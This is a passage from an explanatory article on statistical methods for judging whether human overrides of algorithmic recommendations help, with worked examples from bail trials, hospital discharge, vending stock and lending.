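When the outcome was new crime, showing judges the score did not significantly change their error rate, their false negatives or their false positives. The subtraction also gave no significant evidence that judges overrode either recommendation correctly.

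Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could easily have missed a useful improvement. If the score moved judges only towards its recommendations, it changed about 5.6% of decisions. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that a trial of 2,000 cases would have only a 30% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and a trial of 5,000 cases a 62% chance. The interim data therefore provide little evidence against a benefit of the size the score could plausibly have had.

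The comparison with the score alone is more informative. Following every recommendation would have led to cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with about 25% under the judges. The bounds show that the score alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judges. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. Among non-white arrestees, the score's overall error rate was also significantly higher than that of judges working without it.

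Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked how much weight, ℓ, someone must put on false positives to prefer the judges. For new crime, ℓ had to be at least 1.78. This is the smallest weight at which the judges' advantage is statistically significant even if the unseen outcomes are as favourable to the score as the data allow. It is not an estimate of the point at which judges and the score do equally well. Below this weight, the comparison is ambiguous, and the score alone was not significantly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100.

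The threshold depends on the outcome. In an earlier version of the analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Only 5% of the cases involved new violent crime, so most cash bail counts as needless when violent crime is the only concern, and the harsher score does badly. But a county that considers a violent crime ten times as bad as a needless cash bail would use ℓ = 0.1, which is below the 0.35 threshold, and could not determine from the data whether to prefer the judges.

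These thresholds come from comparing the score with the decisions of judges who had not seen it, so the disagreements behind them are not overrides. The comparison with judges who had seen the score bears directly on the right to override. Its results were similar overall but ambiguous for white arrestees and for men.

The judges' advantage may come largely from leniency. Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judges with a rule of never setting cash bail, and the rule did better when false positives were counted as more than roughly twice as bad as false negatives. Someone with such a high ℓ has good reason to prefer the judges to the score, but equally good reason to prefer abolishing cash bail to keeping the judges' current practice. A comparison like Angelova and colleagues', with a score retuned to release as many people as the judges do, would help separate leniency from skill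 at distinguishing between defendants. Researchers could use the same data to bound the result of that comparison, because the method works for any rule whose decisions they can compute for every case.

Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated this flexibility with Llama 3, a language model from 2024. They gave it the inputs of the Public Safety Assessment and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its decisions were harsher than the judges', with more false positives and a higher error rate. The exercise shows how to test a new algorithm on data from an old trial, but it is not evidence of how current models would perform.

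The researchers also looked for cases in which judges should see or follow the score. Their rule for following it was cautious, replacing the judge's decision only where the score would do better even under the least favourable assumption about the unseen outcomes. This rule and the rule for showing the score both selected only people with the violence flag and fairly high scores for new crime and missed court dates. The gains were small. Showing the score only in the selected cases would lower the error rate by an estimated one percentage point compared with never showing it. Following it only in those cases would lower the worst-case error rate by 0.4 percentage points compared with judges working alone.

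### The final results of the trial

All these findings come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. The full trial ended before their article appeared in 2025. Danser and colleagues summarised its final results in January 2024, but they compared outcomes between the two arms without using the new framework. As of December 2026, Ben-Michael and colleagues appear not to have published a reanalysis of all the cases.

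The final results confirm that the score changed judges' decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, judges released 45% when they saw the printout and 58% when they did not. Most of the others received cash bail of $500 or less. But 28% of people in the shown arm reoffended, compared with 27% in the hidden arm, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

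Earlier evidence on the assessment was contradictory. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe unpublished before-and-after studies of reforms that included it. Two found more releases without any matching change in missed court dates or new crime. Another found fewer missed court dates and less new crime, and a fourth found a long-term rise in missed court dates. The reforms changed other things at the same time, so these studies can't isolate the assessment's effect.

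Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of effect in Dane County. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly. For example, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. The bail decision also seemed to have little effect on people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after one bail decision but not after another.

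If the second explanation is right, we can infer little about the judges' accuracy from the unchanged crime rate. Judges could become much better at predicting who will reoffend without preventing many crimes, because most of the people they correctly assign to cash bail would reoffend anyway. Applying the framework to the full trial could show whether accuracy improved, and the larger sample would make a modest improvement easier to detect.

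It would also expose a limitation of the framework, in which whether a decision is right or wrong depends only on Y(0). Suppose 28 of 100 people would reoffend after release, and cash bail would stop five of them. A judge who sets cash bail for exactly those 28 makes no mistakes by this measure, but prevents only five people from reoffending and burdens the other 23 without preventing any crime. Those 23 cases would add nothing to the effect per override, because these people would reoffend under either decision.

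Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on both potential outcomes, and that using both generally requires stronger assumptions. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) use both in *Triage Score*, with data from a similar trial in Utah. Their method can give different weights to people whom cash bail would stop from reoffending and people who would reoffend either way. To do this, they must assume that the judges' decisions are unconfounded after adjusting for everything the judges could read in the case file.

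## When can the missing outcome be filled in from ordinary records?

Most organisations have no trial data, only logs of what the algorithm recommended, what the human decided and what happened next. To judge an override from such a log, an analyst has to impute, or fill in, the outcome that the original recommendation would have produced. Sometimes the log already contains that outcome. When it doesn't, the analyst has to make an assumption about how people choose which recommendations to override, however many records there are.

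### When the truth comes out whatever anyone decides

Imputation is easiest when the human's decision answers a question without affecting the truth. For example, a program predicts whether it will rain tomorrow, a forecaster may change the prediction, and the next day everybody knows which prediction was right. The same is true of diagnoses at a clinic that later verifies every one, whatever the doctor first said.

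With only two possible answers, to override the program is to give the opposite answer. The program was therefore right in exactly those overrides where the forecaster was wrong. If Y = 1 means that the final answer was wrong, Y(D) − Y(A) is −1 for a correct override and +1 for an incorrect one, so

errors prevented = correct overrides − incorrect overrides.

Suppose the forecaster reviews 1,000 predictions and overrides 120 of them.

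| | Forecasts | Right as issued | Right if the program had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 880 | 800 | 800 |
| Overridden | 120 | 75 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 875 | 845 |

The overrides reduced errors by 30, or one for every four overrides. They were right 62.5% of the time, while the program alone would have been right only 37.5% of the time on the same days. With two possible answers, overrides reduce errors whenever more than half of them are right. The forecasts that the forecaster left alone were right more often, 91% of the time, but the forecaster mostly stepped in on difficult days.

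With three or more possible answers, the human and the program can both be wrong. If the 120 overrides were diagnoses, with the doctor right in 75 and the program right in only 20 of the other 45, the net gain would be 75 − 20 = 55 correct diagnoses. The clinic can still count this gain exactly, because it learns the true disease in every case.

Some errors may also do more harm than others. Suppose all 120 overrides changed "cancer" to "no cancer". The doctor spared 75 patients a false alarm but missed 45 cancers, so the overrides did net harm if a missed cancer is more than 1.67 times as bad as a false alarm. The count also measures only the quality of the answers, not whether patients lived longer, which depends on how doctors treated them afterwards.

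This method fails if the decision affects who gets checked. If only patients with a positive diagnosis have a biopsy, the clinic has selective labels again and cannot count the cancers its doctors missed.

### When the records settle part of the question

Sales records often show what would have happened under a different order. Suppose a program recommends stocking ten bottles of iced tea in a vending machine, and a worker cuts the order to six. If four bottles sell before the next delivery, demand was only four, so stocking ten would also have led to four sales. If all six sell, demand was at least six, and the cut lost between zero and four sales.

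Suppose workers make this cut in 100 machines. In 70 of them some bottles are left over, so the cut lost no sales. In the other 30 the tea sells out, so the cut lost between 0 and 120 sales in total. Each lost sale costs €1 in profit, and each surplus bottle costs €0.50 to throw away. If the cuts lost no sales, they gained the company €200. At worst, they lost 120 sales but avoided 280 surplus bottles, for a gain of €20. The company therefore knows that the cuts raised profit, even though it doesn't know how many sales it lost. If the tea had sold out in 40 machines, the result would have been anywhere from a loss of €40 to a gain of €200, and the company couldn't have known whether the cuts raised profit.

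Upward overrides are easier to judge. If the program recommends six bottles, the worker stocks ten and eight sell, the recommended stock would have sold exactly six. Sales from a larger stock always show what a smaller one would have sold. Downward overrides, the kind that Zhao and colleagues limited in their vending-machine experiment, leave gaps in the records, but sales times can narrow them. If the program recommends ten bottles, the worker stocks six and the sixth sells an hour before the next delivery, the machine probably didn't lose four more sales.

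All this assumes that the amount of stock doesn't affect how many people want to buy. In *AutoVend* (2026), a simulator for testing AI agents that run vending machines, sales are also the smaller of demand and shelf stock, but fuller machines attract more customers, and an item with fewer than five units on display loses appeal in proportion. A shelf that starts with six bottles drops below five after two sales, while one that starts with ten does so only after six. A worker's cut could then reduce sales even in machines that never sold out.

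### When followed cases have to stand in for overridden ones

In the hospital example, a program would have discharged 1,000 patients, but doctors kept 200 of them. The decision to keep or discharge a patient changes that patient's risk. The overridden patients had a complication rate of 21.25%, and the hospital observed patients at home only when doctors followed the program's recommendation.

These patients can stand in for the overridden ones under two conditions. Let X be everything in the records from before the decision, including the recommendation. The first condition is the part of unconfoundedness that this calculation needs:

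E[Y(A) | D ≠ A, X] = E[Y(A) | D = A, X].

The first condition means that, among patients with the same records, those whom doctors kept would have done as well at home, on average, as those whom doctors sent home. The second condition, overlap, requires Pr(D = A | X) > 0 for every kind of patient whom doctors sometimes keep, so doctors must have sent home at least some patients of each such kind.

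The analyst then uses the followed cases to estimate m(x), the average outcome under the recommendation for patients with records x, and averages it over the N overridden patients:

estimate of E[Y(A) | D ≠ A] = (1/N) × Σ m(Xᵢ), summing over overridden patients.

As before, the answer depends on what the hospital wrote down.

| What the records contain | Imputed complication rate at home | Estimated effect per override, in points |
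|---|---|---|
| Neither age nor frailty | 15.6% | +5.6 |
| Age only | 19.9% | +1.3 |
| Frailty | 32.5% | −11.25 |

When frailty is recorded, the calculation is (150 × 0.40 + 50 × 0.10) / 200 = 32.5%, which is the true rate. When it isn't, the calculation assigns every overridden patient the followed patients' overall rate of 15.6%. The formula is the same in all three rows, and an analyst can't tell from the output that the first two results are wrong.

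Overlap can fail because doctors are good at their job. If they kept every frail patient in the hospital, there would be no record of how a frail patient fares at home. Statistical software could still extrapolate from the robust patients, but the result would be a guess about people unlike any the hospital had sent home.

Algorithms create a different overlap problem. Zhou notes that recommendations are typically a fixed function of recorded data, so two patients with identical records never receive different recommendations. This makes it hard to learn how doctors would respond to a new recommendation, but it matters less for judging overrides. That requires only that doctors made different decisions about similar patients after seeing the same recommendation.

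### Two chances to get the model right

A real hospital has hundreds of recorded variables and must estimate m(x) with a statistical model, which may be wrong. An alternative is to model the doctors' choices and give more weight to followed patients who resemble the overridden ones. Each followed patient gets the weight

w(x) = Pr(D ≠ A | x) / Pr(D = A | x).

Doctors kept 150 frail patients and sent 150 home, so a frail patient at home has a weight of 1. They kept 50 robust patients and sent 650 home, so a robust patient at home has a weight of 1/13. The weighted number of complications is 60 + 65/13 = 65, or 32.5% of 200, as before.

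A doubly robust estimator combines the two models. It starts with the imputed outcomes and then corrects them with the weighted errors that the outcome model makes in followed cases:

(1/N) × { Σ m(Xᵢ) over overridden cases + Σ w(Xᵢ) × [Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)] over followed cases }.

Suppose the outcome model ignores frailty and predicts 15.625% for everybody, but the weights are right. The imputed outcomes add up to only 31.25 complications. Among frail patients at home, the model predicted 23.4 complications and 60 occurred, which adds 36.6. Among robust patients at home, it predicted 101.6 and 65 occurred, and weighting that error by 1/13 subtracts 2.8. The total is 65 again. If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average out to zero within each group, so the wrong weights do not bias the total.

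If frailty is missing from the records, neither model can adjust for it and the estimate goes back to 15.6%. The estimator gives the analyst two chances to use the recorded data well, but it cannot correct for missing data. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, study the case where an organisation has all the relevant factors in its historical data but cannot, or may not, use some of them in the algorithm. This helps anyone auditing overrides, who can use nurses' notes that the discharge program did not use, as long as the nurses wrote them before the doctor decided.

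Private information remains the main obstacle. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a small-business lender where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used more "soft" information, the kind that is hard to put in a database. If soft information makes an officer's overrides valuable, two applications with the same database entries may still differ in what the officer knew about them.

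### Bounds for a yes-or-no outcome

If the hospital knows that its doctors act on frailty but doesn't record it, the analyst can no longer defend a single estimate, but can still work out the range of possible effects. Each of the 200 overridden patients either would or wouldn't have had a complication at home, so the total at home would have been between 0 and 200. The total in hospital was 42.5. The overrides therefore caused at most 42.5 complications and prevented at most 157.5.

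Per 100 patients of all kinds, the value of the override right lies between

0.2 × (0.2125 − 1) = −15.75 points and 0.2 × (0.2125 − 0) = +4.25 points.

The true value, −2.25, is inside this range. The range is 20 points wide, the same as the override rate, because each override leaves one unknown outcome that is either 0 or 1. More records of the same kind won't narrow it. The range also always includes zero, because the overridden patients could have had the same complication rate at home as in hospital. Records of a binary outcome therefore can't show by themselves whether overrides help.

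Cases where the human followed the algorithm add nothing to the width of the range, because both chose the same action. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows how much wider the range gets when labels are selective and an analyst ignores this. Suppose a loan officer refuses 300 applicants, and the algorithm would have refused 250 of them. Nobody knows how many of those 250 would have repaid, but the number is the same for the officer and the algorithm, so it cancels out of the difference in their errors. An analyst who bounds each one's errors separately and then subtracts counts the uncertainty twice, which makes the range 500 errors too wide.

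Guerdan and colleagues tried this on about 48,000 synthetic patient records that preserve the averages and correlations of a real dataset. Doctors with access to a risk score had chosen patients for a care programme, and the study asked whether using the score alone would have been better. One measure was the share of patients turned away who really were low-risk. Once the analysis also assumed a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors could have influenced the doctors, the score alone did worse on this measure in every group except white patients under 65. Bounding the measure separately for each policy and then subtracting gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. Because the data are synthetic, Guerdan and colleagues don't draw conclusions about the real programme from these results.

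### Assumptions about direction

An analyst can use medical knowledge to rule out part of the range. For example, they might assume monotone response, meaning that an extra night in hospital never causes a complication that the patient would have avoided at home. All 42.5 overridden patients who had a complication in hospital would then have had one at home too, so the unseen rate is at least 21.25%, and the range shrinks to between −15.75 and 0 points.

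This large apparent gain comes almost entirely from the assumption that an extra night can never hurt. That assumption already implies that these overrides can't have increased complications, so the data add only a limit on how many they prevented. The assumption may also be false. At the second hospital described earlier, longer stays exposed robust patients to infections, and the overrides did harm.

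Another possible assumption is that doctors keep patients who are at least as sick as the ones they send home. The unseen rate is then at least 15.6%, and the range runs from −15.75 to +1.1 points. That range still includes both benefit and harm, but it excludes most of the possible harm. The hospital can support this assumption with evidence about its doctors, without assuming anything about the effect of a hospital stay.

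### How different would the overridden patients have to be?

It is often more useful to calculate how high the overridden patients' risk at home would have to be for the overrides to have prevented complications. Here, it would have to be above 21.25%. Patients whom doctors discharged as the algorithm recommended had a complication rate of 15.625%, so the overrides helped if the patients whom doctors kept would have been more than 21.25 / 15.625 = 1.36 times as likely to have a complication at home.

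People who know the ward can debate whether that number is plausible. In the example the true ratio is 2.08, and a doctor who has seen both groups might well find 1.36 easy to believe. The break-even ratio also changes as the records improve, because the overridden patients are then compared with more similar patients. It is 21.25 / 19.9, or about 1.07, with age on record, and 21.25 / 32.5, or about 0.65, with frailty on record. In the latter case, the finding that overrides help would hold unless the overridden patients were at least a third less likely to have a complication at home than followed patients of the same frailty.

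Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this reasoning into a general method. For cases with recorded characteristics x, call the risk among people whose outcome is in the records μ(x). The analyst picks two multipliers, Γ₁ and Γ₂, and assumes that

Γ₁ × μ(x) ≤ risk among similar people whose outcome is missing ≤ Γ₂ × μ(x).

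Setting both multipliers to 1 gives unconfoundedness. Removing the limits gives the bounds with no assumption at all. Everything in between is a partial assumption, which the analyst can loosen step by step. Applied to the hospital without age or frailty on record, the method gives these results:

| Assumed risk at home, relative to followed patients | Value of the override right, in points |
|---|---|
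| The same | +1.1 |
| 1 to 2 times as high | −2.0 to +1.1 |
| 1 to 3 times as high | −5.1 to +1.1 |
| Anything | −15.75 to +4.25 |

The bounds in the second row exclude the true value of −2.25 because the true ratio of 2.08 is just above the assumed limit of 2. Such bounds are only as trustworthy as the multipliers, which analysts can't determine from the data.

Rambachan and colleagues show how to derive limits on the missing outcome from a proxy, a related outcome that the records contain for everyone. A mortgage lender can't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but may see whether they defaulted on a credit card. The proxy helps if it agrees with the true outcome as often among rejected applicants as among accepted ones. The researchers argue that limits on outcomes are easier to reason about than limits on how strongly hidden facts swayed a human decision, which several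 older methods require.

The researchers applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers built a credit score from the funded loans and found that its mean squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes. The missing outcomes of unfunded applicants could explain away that gap only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones.

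A different measure of accuracy, how well the score separated defaulters from others, showed almost no gap between the two income groups. With a multiplier of only 1.25, the bounds for the two groups overlapped heavily. If the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching from a score that treats funded and unfunded applicants as alike to one that allows for unfunded applicants being twice as risky would also change about one decision in ten. This analysis doesn't test overrides, since some outcomes are missing because customers turned down the bank's offer, but the same calculation works for any decision with a yes-or-no outcome.

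### Why quantities and prices are harder

The bounds for the hospital are usable because a complication rate can't go below zero or above 100%, but profit has no such limits. The width of the bounds is the override rate times the range of possible outcomes. If a product's profit could be anywhere between a €1,000 loss and a €5,000 gain, and managers override 7% of prices, the bounds on average profit per product are €420 apart. That is too wide to be useful to a retailer that earns €50 on a typical product.

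A break-even ratio such as 1.36 can compare two groups' risks, but it also stops being meaningful for comparing their profits when the second group is losing money.

Overlap is also scarcer for pricing decisions. A hospital has plenty of examples of each action when doctors choose between only two, but a manager can choose any price. The retailer needs records of similar coats priced at €80 at the same point in the season to fill in a coat's sales at that price. Without them, it must assume a demand curve, and the estimate then depends on the shape of that curve as well as on unconfoundedness. Products also compete, so a different price for one coat would have changed sales of other coats.

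Economic reasoning can sometimes partly fill in the missing outcome. Suppose an algorithm recommends a price of €80 for a coat that costs the retailer €50, and a manager cuts the price to €60. The retailer sells 25 coats for a profit of €250. If everyone who would buy at €80 would also buy at €60, at most 25 coats would have sold at €80, for a profit of between €0 and €750. The override therefore gained up to €250 or lost up to €500. That range is much narrower than one based on every conceivable profit, but it doesn't show whether the discount raised or lowered profit. Unlike the vending company, which learns the full demand for tea whenever a bottle is left over, the retailer almost never learns what its customers would have paid.

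### Judges who decide from paper

Imputation requires the records to contain everything relevant that the human knew, so it is most convincing where the human knew only what was in the file. Imai and colleagues found such a setting in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision about bail without a hearing, never seeing the arrested person or hearing from lawyers. The judges logged into an online system and read the charges, any criminal history they chose to look up, and the arresting officer's affidavit, which described the arrest in a paragraph or two.

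As in Dane County, the trial randomised whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation. Anyone arrested again stayed in the same arm, but the analysis uses only first arrests, which leaves 9,855 cases. "Release" again means the judge required no cash bail.

The judges were far harsher than the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
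|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release | Cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Not release | Release | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Not release | Cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Judges imposed cash bail in about 76% of cases when they saw the recommendation, compared with 82% when they did not. They still rejected more than 70% of recommendations to release. Overall, they overrode the recommendation in 51.7% of cases, compared with a quarter in Dane County.

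The next table gives the share of people in each group whom police rearrested or cited for a new offence within two years.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Release | Cash bail | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| Not release | Release | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Not release | Cash bail | 23.1% | 23.9% |

The comparison in the right-hand column has selection bias, since judges presumably imposed cash bail on people who looked more dangerous. Before any correction for this, harsh overrides appear to have raised rearrests by three percentage points (14.8% against 11.8%) and lenient overrides to have lowered them by eight (15.9% against 23.9%). Without any assumptions, we can say only that the judges' power to override changed the rearrest rate by somewhere between −44 and +8 points, a range as wide as the override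 rate. The break-even ratio is more helpful. Harsh overrides reduced rearrests if the people who received them would, if released, have been more than 1.25 times as likely to be rearrested as those whom the judges did release on the same recommendation. It would be hard to tell whether they were without the case files.

Imai and colleagues obtained the affidavits and the other materials the judges had read. They argue that, once an analyst adjusts for all of these, nothing else could have influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. If so, when two people with equivalent files received different decisions, it was for reasons unrelated to their risk, such as one judge being stricter than another.

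Adjusting for an affidavit is difficult because no two are alike. Imai and colleagues had an open-source language model reproduce each affidavit and recorded the model's internal numerical representation of the text. A second neural network compressed this representation into a short list of features that help predict the judge's decision and whether the person was rearrested. The researchers then used a doubly robust estimator to adjust for these features, along with age, sex, race, criminal history and the assessment's scores.

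### Counting both potential outcomes

Under this assumption, Imai and colleagues could consider both potential outcomes, which the Dane County analysis did not. A conventional risk score predicts only whether someone will reoffend after release, while their "triage score" would predict how likely the person is to belong to each of four groups.

Suppose an analyst assigns a loss of 1 to a rearrest after release and a loss of 0.2 to cash bail itself. The table compares the loss from each decision when the analyst leaves out rearrests after cash bail, as in a risk score, and when they are counted in full.

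| Person | Release | Cash bail, later rearrest ignored | Cash bail, later rearrest counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rearrested | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rearrested only if released | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rearrested only after cash bail | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Rearrested either way | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Counting both outcomes reverses the conclusion in the bottom row, where cash bail prevents nothing.

Nobody can tell which row a given person belongs in. Imai and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the total loss to be a sum of two parts, one that depends on the outcome after release and one that depends on the outcome after cash bail. The average loss then depends only on how often each outcome occurs, and under unconfoundedness the analyst can estimate the two separately. The analyst can also add "regret", a penalty for choosing one option when the other would have led to no rearrest. The method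 does not allow a penalty that applies only to a particular combination of outcomes, such as an extra penalty for cash bail when the person would not have been rearrested under either decision.

### What the Utah data show

Imai and colleagues tested for what range of costs they could be confident that judges did better with the recommendation than without it. Judges who saw it used less cash bail, so the result depended heavily on how costly cash bail is. The higher that cost, the more often judges did better with the recommendation. Counting rearrests after cash bail generally widened the range of values that favoured showing the recommendation, but narrowed it for violent crime when regret was left out. A small amount of regret also widened the range, and larger amounts made less difference.

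The trial therefore doesn't support a single conclusion about the recommendation. One of its two main analyses compares judges who saw the recommendation with judges who didn't, and the other compares current practice with the best simple decision rule that the researchers could fit to the data. Neither measures the value of letting judges override the recommendation. The same method could compare the judges' decisions with the recommendation alone, and that comparison would be well worth publishing in a place where judges override half the recommendations.

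It would also depend more on unconfoundedness. When the choice is simply between release and cash bail, random assignment is enough to compare the two arms, as in Dane County. Evaluating the algorithm alone or any new rule requires unconfoundedness, because the analyst must then fill in what would have happened under decisions the judges did not make.

The assumption could fail for several reasons. Judges chose how far to search a person's criminal history online, and the analysis includes the history used by the assessment but no separate record of each judge's search. A judge might also remember someone from years before. If one of the study's four counties had both stricter judges and more active police, cash bail would be associated with more rearrests even if bail had no effect on them. The analysis doesn't include county as a variable, although the affidavits may reveal it indirectly.

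Compressing the text can also remove information that the judge used. A judge who reads that the victim and the suspect live together may treat that as decisive. If the neural network drops this detail, the analysis can't account for it, even though it was in the file. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the features it learns keep everything relevant to both the decision and the outcome.

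Overlap is also a concern. Judges imposed cash bail in about four out of five cases, and they may have released almost no one facing the most serious charges. For those defendants, the estimated outcome of release would come from the model rather than from observed outcomes.

Even so, real decisions are unlikely to offer a much better setting for imputation than this. A hospital could come close to it with a remote doctor who reviews only the chart, because the chart would then hold nearly everything the doctor knew. If the doctor were at the bedside, the hospital would first have to find a way to record what the doctor saw.

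## What can natural experiments show about overrides?

When records omit much of what the human knew, researchers can sometimes use chance events in place of a randomized trial. For example, a defendant may go before whichever judge is on duty, or a software fault may change the scores on some screens but not others. Economists call such an event a natural experiment if it sorts cases roughly at random.

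A duty rota solves one problem with comparing people who override often and people who rarely do, which is that their cases may differ. One of the two equally good doctors described earlier looked worse only because more of that doctor's patients were frail. If a rota assigns the patients, both doctors receive the same mix on average, so any lasting difference in results comes from what the doctors do.

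Treating the rota like the coin toss in a trial, and dividing the difference in complications by the difference in override rates, can make overrides look harmful when they are not. Suppose two doctors at the first hospital each receive 1,000 patients by rota, 300 of them frail, and neither doctor's overrides raise anyone's risk. One overrides the program to keep 150 patients, all frail, and has a complication rate of 16.75%. The other keeps 200 patients picked at random, 60 of them frail, and has a rate of 18.1%. The second doctor overrides the program five percentage points more often and has a complication rate 1.35 points higher, so the ratio wrongly implies that each extra override raises a patient's risk by 27 points.

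The ratio fails because it relies on monotonicity, the assumption that the doctor who overrides more often makes all the other doctor's overrides plus some others. Doctors who differ in skill don't behave like that, and neither do judges.

### Comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues used a rota without relying on that assumption. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The court sits day and night and judges rotate through its shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. The judge first receives a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

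The measure introduced earlier is the misconduct rate among the people a judge released, minus the rate among those the algorithm would have released if set to release the same share. The court's records contain only the first rate, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained.

An invented example shows how they fill the gap. Three judges each receive 1,000 defendants by rota. A cut-off that releases 80% of defendants would release the 800 with the lowest scores from each judge's caseload. The table covers only those defendants.

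| Judge | Low-scoring defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 560 of 800 (70%) | 12% |
| B | 640 of 800 (80%) | 12.5% |
| C | 720 of 800 (90%) | 13% |

Nobody released all 800. But the rota gives every judge the same mix, so the misconduct rate if all 800 were released would be the same for all three judges. The observed rate rises by half a point for every ten points of leniency. Extending that trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone below the cut-off gives an estimate of 13.5%, or 108 of the 800.

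Judge B also released 160 of the 200 high-scoring defendants, for a total of 800 releases. Of those released, 124 committed misconduct, a rate of 15.5%. The algorithm would have released the 800 low-scoring defendants, with a misconduct rate of 13.5%, so Judge B's discretion added two percentage points. The whole difference comes from the 160 low-scoring defendants Judge B detained, 28 of whom would have committed misconduct, and the 160 high-scoring defendants released in their place, 44 of whom did.

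Angelova and colleagues repeat the extrapolation for a series of cut-offs, from one that would release just under 70% of defendants to one that would release all of them. They join the results with straight lines to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.

An earlier method, which Lakkaraju and colleagues called contraction, avoids extrapolation by using only outcomes that the court has observed. It starts from the most lenient judge. If that judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, the court knows how all 900 behaved. To imitate an algorithm that releases 800, the analyst counts the 100 with the highest risk scores as detained and compares the remaining 800 with the people released by a judge whose release rate was 80%. However, the lenient judge's own 100 detentions stay in place, so the method tests the algorithm combined with that judge's decisions. It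 also relies on the caseload of the most lenient judges, which may be small.

### Why the judges need not be equally skilled

If monotonicity held, two judges with the same release rate would release the same people and have the same misconduct rate. But in this city, judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates, and the rate for a judge at the 90th percentile was 6.6 percentage points higher than for a judge at the 10th.

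The extrapolation can work even when judges differ in skill, because skill stops mattering as the release rate approaches 100%. Two judges of different skill who both release everyone will have the same misconduct rate, apart from luck. Individual judges can therefore be well above or below the line, as long as the line gives the correct misconduct rate at 100%.

A straight line fitted mostly to stricter judges could misestimate the misconduct rate that would result from releasing all low-scoring defendants if the relationship between release and misconduct rates bends. Suppose the most lenient judges detain only the most alarming 5% of these defendants, 60% of whom would commit misconduct if released. If the other 95% have a misconduct rate of 13%, the rate for everyone is about 15.4%, but the line might give 13.5%. That error would make the algorithm look better than it is and the judges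 look worse.

Angelova and colleagues tested for this in two ways. When they gave more weight to the judges with release rates closest to 100%, the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants fell from 14.7% to 13.5%, whereas a bend of that kind should have raised it. They also extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the few remaining defendants. Even under the assumption most favorable to the judges, 87% of them did worse than the algorithm.

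Without the rota, the same records would have shown only that somewhere between none and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The share would be none if all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct when released, and 98% if none of them would have. These are the binary bounds from the previous section, applied to each judge.

### What the overrides did in the mid-Atlantic city

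In a 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues estimated that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. They estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1) and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than a rule that released defendants at random. Their 2025 article in the *Review of Economic Studies* repeats the 90% and 10% estimates and describes most judges' overrides as no better than random.

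The comparison with chance is the least secure of these results. A random rule would produce the misconduct rate of defendants in general, which is 14.7% by extrapolation. The 83% of defendants whom the judges released had a rate of 15.9%. If both figures are right, the detained defendants would have had a rate of only (14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17, or about 9%, which would mean that the judges jailed people who were safer, on average, than those they released.

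That is possible, but the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, and dividing by 0.17 raises that to about six points, so the data are also compatible with judges having detained people of average risk. The share of judges who did worse than chance has a standard error of 14 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 97%. The evidence is stronger that most judges did worse than the algorithm.

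The differences between judges partly persisted over time, so they were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When they predicted from the earlier half that a judge would be one point worse than the algorithm, that judge was on average 0.69 points worse in the later half (standard error 0.27). But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy for a court to reliably identify its best judges from these data and let only them override.

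The better judges could not be identified from their CVs either. They overrode the algorithm as often as the other judges and had similar experience, politics and legal training. Of eight characteristics tested, only a past career in law enforcement predicted performance, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That result barely passes the usual significance test, and eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

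### What do the better judges do differently?

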